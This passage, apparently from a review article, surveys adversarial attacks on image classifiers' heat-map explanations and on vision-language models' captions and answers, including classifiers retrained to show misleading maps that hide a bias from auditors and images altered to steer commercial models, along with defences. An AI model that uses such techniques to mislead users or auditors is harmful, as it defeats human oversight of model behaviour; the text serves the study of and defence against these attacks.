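Sarpong and Commey say it is well documented that manipulation can produce arbitrary maps while barely changing the prediction. The evidence from altered images comes mainly from pixel-level explanation methods. Neither Ghorbani and colleagues nor Dombrowski and colleagues tested Grad-CAM or SHAP, which most region-captioning systems use. The evidence against Grad-CAM comes from altered classifiers. Babadi and Karimipour cite work in which a wrapper around a model controlled the values that SHAP and LIME produced.

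### Why the map can turn while the score stays level

All the pictures that get the same score from a classifier form a surface, like a contour line on a map of hills. The gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour. Its direction stays the same along a straight stretch of the contour, but where the contour bends sharply, a short step along it can turn the gradient a long way without changing the score.

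Suppose a picture has only two patches, a dog's face with brightness $a$ and some sky with brightness $b$, and the score for "dog" is the larger of $a$ and $b$. The contours of this score are L-shaped, with a corner where $a=b$.

| Face | Sky | Score | Heat on face | Heat on sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

A change of 0.01 in each patch moves all the heat from the face to the sky. Both maps are correct, because in the first picture only a brighter face would raise the score, and in the second only a brighter sky would. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise conclude from their results that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both pictures, and that the network itself is fragile. Computing gradients more exactly would therefore not help.

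Networks that use ReLU contain a great many such corners. Dombrowski and colleagues analysed a version with rounded corners, which replaces ReLU with a smooth function called softplus. A number $\beta$ sets how sharp the corners remain. For two nearby pictures $p$ and $p_0$ with the same score, they proved that

$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta C\,d(p,p_0)$$

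Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $d$ is the distance between the pictures along the contour, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. With a curvature of 100, a move of 0.01 could change $h$ by as much as 1, a turn of 60 degrees. This is an upper limit, so strong curvature allows a large turn but does not guarantee one. It also covers only plain gradients, though the experiments suggest something similar holds for LRP.

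The number of pixels matters too. A change of 0.01 in each of 100 pixels can shift a sum by 1, and the same change in 150,000 colour values can shift it by 1,500. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to manipulate than ImageNet photographs, which fits this explanation.

### Classifiers altered to mislead

Altering a picture changes only that picture's heat map, but altering the classifier can produce misleading maps for unaltered pictures, including ones its developer has never seen. A developer might do this to hide a bias from a regulator.

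Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained three standard ImageNet classifiers to keep their labels while producing misleading maps. They then measured how often the Grad-CAM maps met their criteria for success on 10,000 pictures that they had not used in training:

| Intended effect on Grad-CAM | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
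|---|---|---|---|
| Heat moves to the picture's edges | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| The hottest areas lose their heat | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| The centre of the heat shifts | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |

The accuracy of these nine models fell by only 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points. Heo and colleagues also tried to swap the elephant and fire engine maps in pictures that contained both. With Grad-CAM, the swap worked on ResNet50 for 76% of the elephant maps and 87.5% of the fire engine maps, but almost never on DenseNet121.

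Retraining might have changed what the classifier relied on, in which case the new maps would be accurate. Heo and colleagues checked this by removing pixels from 10,000 pictures. When they removed pixels in the order of importance given by the original maps, the original DenseNet121 and an altered one responded almost identically. Removing pixels in the order given by the altered maps had less effect than removing them in a random order. The altered classifier therefore still relied on much the same regions as before, but its maps highlighted other regions. Grad-CAM had passed Adebayo and colleagues' checks with random weights and shuffled labels, so passing those checks does not protect a method against this kind of manipulation.

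Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why such classifiers exist. Real pictures are a tiny part of all possible grids of pixels, and training determines the classifier's scores only for pictures like the real ones. Suppose two neighbouring pixels at the edge, $p$ and $q$, have the same brightness in every real photograph. A classifier could then add $100\times(p-q)$ to a score without changing its output on any real photograph. But this would add 100 to the gradient at $p$ and subtract 100 at $q$, so the map would highlight the edge.

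They proved a general version for plain gradients and two related methods. If real pictures vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, then for any classifier and any chosen heat maps, there is another classifier that gives the same output on every real picture and nearly matches the chosen heat maps. The matching error is at most the number of independent ways of varying divided by the number of pixel values. With 1,500 ways of varying and 150,000 pixel values, it would be at most 1%.

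In experiments on three collections of small images, they altered classifiers so that their heat maps showed the number 42. The structural similarity between these maps and the target was around 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered classifier produced misleading heat maps with all three gradient-based methods they tested.

*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) describes a weakness specific to Grad-CAM and its relatives. These methods explain one logit, but the softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 14, 12 and 11. If a network adds the same amount to every logit, and that amount depends on the edge of the picture, the edge doesn't affect the label, but Grad-CAM can still highlight it. DiffGradCAM instead explains the logit minus the average of the others,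 so the shared amount cancels out.

On unaltered networks, this version gives almost the same maps as Grad-CAM. The researchers then retrained four ImageNet networks to put heat at the edges and measured how much each method's maps changed over 5,000 pictures (mean squared difference, lower is better):

| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
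| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |

DiffGradCAM's maps changed much less than Grad-CAM's on three networks and slightly more on ConvNeXt. Grad-CAM++, an older variant that weights each cell of a channel separately, subtracts nothing but did about as well as DiffGradCAM on those three networks, so using a single logit is probably not the only problem. Piland and colleagues compared all the methods on the same altered networks, but a developer who expected an auditor to use DiffGradCAM could try to mislead that method instead.

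### From a changed map to a false explanation

Suppose a system crops the highlighted region of the altered truck photograph and asks a VLM to describe it. The VLM correctly describes a white cloud, and the user takes this as the reason for the label "trailer truck". That explanation is almost certainly false, because the classifier gave the same label before the heat moved to the cloud.

The VLM has made no mistake, so neither a better VLM nor more questions about the crop would reveal the problem. A user who compares the answer with the crop will find that they match.

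In this case the user might be suspicious, since a cloud is an odd reason to label an image a truck, and might then discard or retrain a classifier that works properly. The reverse case is harder to notice. If a classifier recognises cats by a red dot in the corner, and someone alters it so that the heat map highlights the cat, the VLM will describe whiskers and striped fur. Screening the captions for problems would also miss the shortcut, because the manipulation keeps it out of the highlighted region.

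None of these manipulation studies captioned the changed maps, so nobody has measured how often the captions would change too. That probably depends on how a system turns the map into a region. If the old and new regions share two-thirds of their area, both crops may contain the dog, and the caption may stay the same.

A system that passes on only the highest point, as Natarajan and Nambiar's VALE does, is likely to be more vulnerable to small changes in the heat map. Suppose the truck's grille has a value of 0.31, its cab 0.28, the cloud 0.30 and the road 0.11. If the grille falls to 0.30 and the cloud rises to 0.31, a threshold of 0.2 would still keep the grille, the cab and the cloud. VALE, however, would outline the truck the first time and the cloud the second, and its VLM would describe a different object. This is an inference from the design, which Natarajan and Nambiar did not test.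 VALE's heat map comes from SHAP, which does not use gradients, so the results for gradient maps do not show how easily someone could move the highest point in a SHAP map.

### Smoothing the map

Sharp corners let the heat map change, so one defence is to smooth them. Dombrowski and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and computed the heat map from a copy that replaced ReLU with softplus, using a small $\beta$. In the two-patch example, the heat on the face becomes $1/(1+e^{-\beta(a-b)})$, and the sky gets the rest.

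| Version | Heat on face at (0.50, 0.49) | Heat on face at (0.49, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Original (ReLU) | 1 | 0 |
| β = 100 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| β = 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

With $\beta=10$, the perturbation hardly changes the heat map. In the experiments, lowering $\beta$ recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures for all six methods. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of a picture, worked similarly but typically needed 10 to 50 runs, while the softplus version needed one. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. This was still possible with either kind of smoothing, but much harder than manipulating the unsmoothed maps.

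Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, object that explaining one network with a different one defeats the purpose of the explanation. The example supports this objection. If the face has a brightness of 0.9 and the sky 0.1, the original classifier ignores small changes in the sky, but a smoothed map with $\beta=1$, about the value Dombrowski and colleagues recommend, gives the sky 31% of the heat. Their networks differ greatly from this example, so the distortion may be smaller in practice, but it is still a drawback of the method.

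Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, argue that smoothing is not enough, because Ghorbani and colleagues had already used softplus when they designed their perturbations. This objection is weaker than it looks, because softplus with a large $\beta$ is almost the same as ReLU, and the defence depends on a small $\beta$. The paper's experiments are better evidence. The team retrained networks to keep the score level in directions at right angles to the gradient, and compared them with networks that only used softplus. On small greyscale images of clothing, under the largest perturbations, the rank correlation between the maps before and after was 0.69 with the extra training and 0.54 without it, so neither method kept the maps nearly unchanged.

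### Averaging several maps

Rieger and Hansen proposed averaging the maps of several methods, which requires no change to the network. They had found that a perturbation designed for one method often has much less effect on another. They averaged plain gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, and assumed the attacker knew which methods were in the average. On 100 photographs, the attack raised the map's correlation with the attacker's target by 0.54 for the average, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods.

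In a second test, the attacker tried to remove all the heat from a square in the middle of the picture. The averaged map kept 14% of that heat, while the maps from single methods kept 1% to 6%. Averaging makes manipulation harder, but an attacker can still remove most of the heat from the centre or move the map a long way towards a chosen target. Rieger and Hansen left Grad-CAM out of these tests because they focused on methods that earlier work had shown to be vulnerable.

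Altered classifiers are harder to defend against, because whoever retrains the network can target several explanation methods at once. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of a picture, gives some protection. When Heo and colleagues tried to mislead it, the classifier lost about 10 percentage points of top-five accuracy before the maps looked convincingly wrong, a drop that an auditor would notice. Anders and colleagues instead remove the part of the gradient that points away from real pictures, because training does little to constrain the classifier in those directions. The maps of the original and altered classifiers then looked very similar. But the method has to estimate how real pictures vary, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for the small CIFAR-10 pictures, and Anders and colleagues call it computationally demanding and challenging for ImageNet.

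### Stable maps and correct maps

A map can resist manipulation and still be wrong. A method that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) criticises earlier defences because they can produce stable maps that still point to misleading regions. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that training a network to resist wrong labels makes its maps sharper but can make them less stable, and that smoothing the network's internal channels during training restores stability.

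Running the classifier again on an edited picture is a more direct safeguard. In Heo and colleagues' test, removing the pixels that the altered maps ranked highest had less effect than removing random ones, which showed that the maps were wrong. Realistic edits should work even against the classifiers that Anders and colleagues describe. By their theorem, the original and altered classifiers agree on every realistic picture, so if the original relies on snow, replacing the snow with grass lowers both scores equally, whatever the heat maps show. The theorem doesn't cover unrealistic pictures, such as one with a black rectangle in place of the snow, so the altered classifier may score those differently.

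## Changing the captions and answers

In the trailer truck example, a VLM correctly described the wrong region. Even when the heat map highlights the right region, someone can alter the picture so that the answering model describes that region wrongly. VLMs already make mistakes without an attacker when they describe what is usual instead of what is there, but an attacker can choose which mistake the model makes.

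### Captions that change while the regions stay

In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested whether a model that finds a region before describing it is harder to mislead than one that takes in the whole picture at once. They used DenseCap, which boxes many regions and captions each one, and had full access to the model. They altered photographs slightly, aiming to keep the boxes in place while changing the captions to a sentence of their choice.

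It worked almost every time. In one photograph, DenseCap still found the plates but captioned all of them "a window on a building". The researchers also altered several copies of another photograph, and the copies looked identical to one another. In four of them, the top boxes surrounded the same tree, and the tree's captions matched the sentences the researchers had chosen, including "the water is calm" and "a key on a keyboard".

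The main test paired each of 1,000 photographs with each of five sentences, and only 17 of the 5,000 pairs failed, all with the sentence "white clouds in blue sky". The standard was lenient, since a pair counted as a success if any of DenseCap's five most confident captions roughly matched the sentence. A stricter standard required the single most confident caption to match the sentence exactly, and only three of the five sentences met it for at least half of the photographs.

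A box in the right place is therefore no evidence that the caption is right. Anyone who checks an explanation only by looking at where the region is can miss a wrong caption, as they would have with the plates.

### Wrong answers that suit the question

Xu and colleagues also attacked MCB and N2NMN, two VQA models that use attention. MCB runs the same network for every question, while N2NMN assembles a different one for each. For 100 questions that both models had answered correctly, the researchers picked a wrong but sensible answer and altered the picture to produce it. Both models gave that answer all 100 times. In a larger test with 30,000 combinations of picture, question and answer, the attack succeeded between 94% and 96% of the time.

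Attention did not protect the models, because they compute it from the same altered pixels. Xu and colleagues show attention maps for three of the pictures. When the answer to "What does this sign say?" changed from "stop" to "one way", the attention moved from the stop sign to a street sign, a long metal rectangle like a one-way sign. When a model called a train a "bus", the attention moved from the rails to windows that could have belonged to a bus. Someone checking these answers against the attention maps would have found that the two matched, though three examples can't show how often this happens.

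The attack rarely worked when the chosen answer was of the wrong type, such as a number in reply to a question about colour. Success rates fell to 7.8% for MCB and 4.6% for N2NMN. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the language prior, the model's learned expectation of which answers go with which questions.

In an invented example of how the prior works, a model scores each answer by adding a number from the question to a number from the picture. An altered picture can add at most 8 points to any answer. The picture really shows a red collar.

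| Answer to "What colour is the collar?" | From the question | From the original picture | Total | Highest total after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| Blue | 5 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| Three | −10 | 0 | −10 | −2 |

The attacker can use the 8 points to make "blue" overtake the 9 points that "red" has in the original picture, but can't do the same for "three". The prior blocks answers that make no sense but doesn't separate a true colour from a false one, so it stops the errors that a user would have caught anyway. A result from Xu and colleagues fits this account. They asked models "What sport is this?" about 5,000 ordinary pictures, and they could induce every answer that a model gave at least once, sport or not, in an altered picture with a probability above 10%.

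A request such as "describe this region" offers even less protection, because almost any description is the right type of answer. In the DenseCap results, for example, the model had no question to rule out a keyboard in a tree.

### Explanations that contradict one another

Rewording a question can change a model's explanation without any hidden perturbation. Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, studied VQA models that give a reason with each answer (NLE stands for natural language explanation). When the question was why a woman was wearing goggles, one model's response was that they protected her eyes. When "wearing" was changed to "using", the response became "to photograph because the woman is using a camera".

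Rewording had a small effect on average. On the VQA-X dataset, a measure of wording shared with human explanations fell by 4% compared with a milder change that only made one noun plural. On the A-OKVQA dataset, a related measure fell by 1.9%.

Removing an object from the picture had a larger effect. The researchers removed objects that neither the question nor the answer mentioned, and compared the results with those of two methods that disturb a picture's features without removing anything. Correctness is a score out of 5.

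| VQA-X | Two comparison methods | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of all explanations | 2.79 and 2.72 | 2.20 |
| Correctness when the answer was right | 3.03 and 2.98 | 2.39 |
| Answers that were right | 74.1% and 72.6% | 70.1% |

These figures probably overstate the fault. Yeh and colleagues chose objects that the human explanation mentioned, so the objects were irrelevant only in that the question and answer did not name them. A good explanation of the edited picture would have to leave out the missing object, so it would match the human explanation less well. However, some of the new explanations were false. Given a photograph of a man in modern clothes on a ski slope, the model correctly answered that the photo was not old and cited the clothes. After the researchers removed the people, it still answered correctly but gave the reason "it is in black and white", although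 the photograph was in colour.

To remedy rewording, Yeh and colleagues had GPT-4o write a sentence of background knowledge about each question, and trained the model to use it. For "Is this room neat?", the sentence explained that cleanliness means an absence of dirt and clutter. The model's reason changed from "there is a toilet and a sink" to a lack of dirt on the floor. The remedy depends on the sentence being relevant, but for a question about whether a dress had sleeves, GPT-4o once supplied a fact about a dress that became famous online for its ambiguous colours.

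The models in this study paired a CLIP image encoder with DistilGPT2, a small language model from 2019. Yeh and colleagues left larger models such as LLaVA to future work, so these effects may differ in size in current VLMs.

A model can give contradictory explanations and still report its reasons faithfully, as Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) explain in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is there an animal in the image?" because there is a dog, and "no" to "Can you see a Husky in the image?" because there is no dog. It may have detected the dog while processing the first question and missed it while processing the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would lie in how the model decides. The paper's experiment, which used pairs of sentences instead of pictures, found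 about 443 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations, starting from 9,824 test examples. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand found none.

Camburu and colleagues wrote about models that explain themselves. When a separate VLM instead answers questions about the region a classifier attends to, a contradiction in its answers is evidence only about the VLM. The classifier never receives the questions, so they can't affect its label.

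### Altered pictures and current models

Newer VLMs describe pictures far better than older ones but are still easy to mislead. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) changed 7 of the 577 patches that captioning models divide a picture into, about 1.2% of its area, and got the models to produce captions the attacker chose in 94% to 96% of cases. The same change works on different pictures.

Most of these attacks need access to the model's internal settings, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish. But a picture altered to mislead one model often misleads others too. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 1,000 pictures. The researchers altered them using only openly available models, changing each colour value by at most 16 on the 0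 to 255 scale, then asked commercial models to describe the altered pictures. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o judged that the description had the same main subject as a different picture the researchers had chosen in advance.

| Commercial model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
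| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% |

The new method's success rate averaged 75.0% over the six models in the main test and 66.7% over five more recent ones that Jia and colleagues tested in August 2026. The best earlier method averaged 58.9% and 45.2% on the same two groups, so the newer models resisted attacks better, but their advantage was smaller against the new method. These rates measure changes of subject, such as describing a different animal, so they do not show that an attacker can control a small detail, such as whether a leopard's fur has rosettes or stripes.

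Attacks on finer judgments have transferred less well to other models. Qian (2026), in *JECA^2*, altered tampered photographs so that a VLM trained to detect tampering would judge them real. The same pictures caused GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro to get between 11.9% and 18.2% of their previously correct judgments wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise. Those models are much older than the ones Jia and colleagues tested, so the difference probably comes from the method and the task rather than better defences.

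Letting a model examine a picture more closely does not always help. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that can zoom in on and highlight parts of a picture as it reasons. In the published example, the model took these steps but failed to recover the evidence from an altered picture, and it answered wrongly.

### What a user would notice

An explanation of a classifier's decision can now fail in at least four places: the label, the heat map, the conversion of the map into a region, and the answer. If the classifier labels a photograph of a husky on snow "husky" but relies on the snow, a correct explanation would mention snow.

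| What fails | What the user sees | Would the user notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Wolf", with heat on the snow | Probably, if they can tell a husky from a wolf |
| Heat map | "Husky", with heat on the dog's ear and an accurate description of the ear | Probably not |
| Region | "Husky", with an outline of the dog, because the segmentation model replaced the snow with the nearest object | Only if the system also shows the heat map |
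| Answer | "Husky", with heat on the snow and a description of white fur | Yes, if they look closely at the region |
| Label and answer | "Wolf", with a description of a wolf's coat | Only if they can tell a husky from a wolf |
| Heat map and answer | "Husky", with heat on the ear and a false detail about the ear | They might catch the detail, but not the missing snow |

The false answer is easier for users to catch than the moved heat map because it conflicts with something else on the screen, as when the words "white fur" appear beside a crop of snow. The moved heat map conflicts only with the classifier, and users can't see that conflict.

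Someone who wants to hide a shortcut may therefore only need to move the heat map. Changing the answer is useful when the map can't be moved far enough, or when a user asks a specific question such as "Is there any snow in this region?" and the crop still contains snow.

No published experiment appears to alter both a classifier's heat map and a separate model's answer while the label stays fixed. Qian's attack comes closest. It raised the background's share of the heat in the tampering detector's Grad-CAM map from about 12% to at least 70%. However, it also changed the label from "fake" to "real", and a single model produced both the label and the written explanation, which usually supported the new label. The full attack also needed access to the model's internal version of the prompt as well as the picture.

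In Qian's comparison with older methods, two that altered only the picture changed the label in most cases, but the text often still mentioned signs of tampering, which would have given a reader reason to doubt the label. GPT-4 rated how well the text supported the new label at 2.05 and 2.31 out of 5 for these methods, and at 4.15 for Qian's full attack. Qian suggests checking whether an explanation refers to the regions that the heat map highlights. This would catch text that doesn't match the map, but probably not an attack that changes both consistently.

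*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) covers the case where the label stays fixed, in classifiers that name the concepts behind a label. Altering a picture can remove the relevant concepts and introduce irrelevant ones without changing the prediction. These classifiers produce the concepts themselves, so the result does not show that the same method would work on a separate VLM.

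A combined attack on a region-captioning system would be harder than any of the attacks above because one altered picture would have to meet several conditions. The system may also crop and enlarge the picture before the VLM receives it, which could weaken the alteration. But each part of the attack has worked separately, so the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that the combined attack would fail.

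### When both models use the same encoder

A separate answering model can check the classifier's output, but the check is more informative if the two models process the picture independently. Many systems reuse the same image encoder, the network that turns a picture into vectors. For example, CLIP can serve as a classifier, and LLaVA-1.5 gets all its visual information from a CLIP encoder.

An alteration could move the encoder's vectors for a husky towards those for a wolf, so that the CLIP classifier outputs "wolf" and LLaVA describes a wolf. The user would then see two outputs that agree because of a single error.

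Xu and colleagues saw this effect with their two VQA models, MCB and N2NMN. Of 100 pictures altered to mislead MCB, 79 also misled N2NMN into the chosen answer. Of 100 altered to mislead N2NMN, 60 also misled MCB. In earlier work on image classifiers, almost no attacks with a chosen label had carried over from one network to another. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to both VQA models using features from the same network, ResNet-152. The models were otherwise very different in design, but this gave little protection.

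A shared encoder has the opposite effect if the attacker wants the label to stay the same. The answer and the label depend on the same vectors, so changing one risks changing the other. This is only a partial safeguard, because a CLIP classifier uses one vector for the whole picture, while a VLM usually works from separate vectors for its patches. In a simplified example, the classifier averages the evidence for "dog" over four patches:

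| Patch | Evidence for "dog", original | Evidence for "dog", altered |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Top right | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Bottom left | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Bottom right | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average of the patch vectors is the same, so the label doesn't change. The heat map moves from the top of the picture to the bottom, and a VLM that uses the same vectors might describe a dog at the bottom.

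Babadi and Karimipour showed that something like this is possible in CLIP itself. Their alterations moved the heat between patches, while the similarity between the old and new vectors for the whole picture stayed between about 0.8 and 0.98 (1 would mean the same direction). Alterations made with one version of CLIP also worked on another, though more weakly. The hottest patches before and after had an overlap of 0.44 to 0.47 on the version used to make the alteration, and 0.63 on the other.

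Choosing an answering model with a different encoder is sensible because it takes little effort and removes the most obvious shared fault. But it isn't enough, because Jia and colleagues' alterations misled commercial models whose encoders they could not inspect.

### Asking more models, or asking again

Users could also send the region to several VLMs and compare the answers. Jia and colleagues don't report how many of their 1,000 altered pictures misled all three models, but their figures put the number between 294 and 696. Of the pictures, 304 failed to mislead GPT-5.5, 178 failed to mislead Claude Opus 4.8 and 224 failed to mislead Gemini 3.5 Flash. The lower limit assumes that no picture failed with more than one model, and the upper limit assumes that the failures overlapped as much as possible.

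Comparing these three models would therefore have exposed between 30% and 71% of the altered pictures, assuming that each model received the same ones. That is a useful gain for a few extra queries. But in at least 29% of cases, the models, which come from three companies, would all have named the same false subject, and a user who treated agreement as confirmation would have become more confident in it.

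Rephrasing the question and asking the same model again is a weaker check. An alteration aimed at one question may not change the answers to others, so a contradiction is a good reason to look at the picture. But contradictions also occur without any attack, as with the goggles. And if the alteration has changed the encoder's output for the whole region, the model will answer every version of the question from the same false information.

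Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tried changing LLaVA-1.5's prompt, either by warning the model that the picture might be altered or by adding random text. Under a strong attack, the gains were marginal. They conclude that the weakness lies mainly in the encoder, which produces misleading vectors before the language model combines them with the question. *PDA* (2026) describes a more thorough version of this defence, which paraphrases a question and splits it into smaller ones. Smaller questions at least give the user more statements to compare with the region.

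### Hardened encoders

If the encoder is the main weakness, the natural remedy is to train it on altered pictures so that the alterations change its vectors less. Malik and colleagues compared several encoders trained this way in LLaVA-1.5. The attacker had full access to the model, tried to make its output as wrong as possible, and could change each colour value by at most 8. They scored captions with CIDEr and answers by accuracy.

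| Encoder | Captions, original pictures | Captions, altered pictures | Answers, original pictures | Answers, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE (CLIP, hardened afterwards) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L (hardened from the start) | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with the rest of LLaVA also hardened | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

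Hardening the image encoder from the start, on a very large collection of pictures with text, gave much better protection than adjusting an ordinary CLIP encoder later, and it reduced accuracy on original pictures less. Even so, the best version lost more than half of its caption score and about two-fifths of its correct answers when the pictures were altered. Hardening only the rest of LLaVA, with an ordinary CLIP encoder, lowered the caption score on original pictures from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model still scored zero on altered ones.

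Results vary with the attack and the measure. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) improved on FARE by only about two CIDEr points and one percentage point of accuracy. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that a hardened LLaVA still identified the original object in 85.3% of captions and 79.4% of answers after an attack on single objects. That test used 300 photographs and measured only whether the model named the right object, which is easier than describing it accurately.

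Hardened encoders read text less well, which is a particular drawback for people looking for shortcuts such as watermarks. On questions about text in unaltered pictures, LLaVA scored 42.9% with ordinary CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 31.0% with FARE.

Cleaning the picture before the VLM receives it takes less computation than hardening the model. Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise raised the scores of ordinary LLaVA on altered pictures from near zero to about the level of the hardened models, with little loss on original ones. The noise raised the similarity between the encoder's vectors for the altered and original pictures from 0.53 to 0.71. It also worked against an attacker who expected noise, but not against one with complete knowledge of the defence. In a test by Jia and colleagues with 100 pictures per model, six cleaning methods reduced the attacks' average success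 rate from 85.5% to 68.8%, and the best of them reduced it to 58.7%.

Hardening or cleaning protects only the description, so neither can correct a heat map that has already moved.
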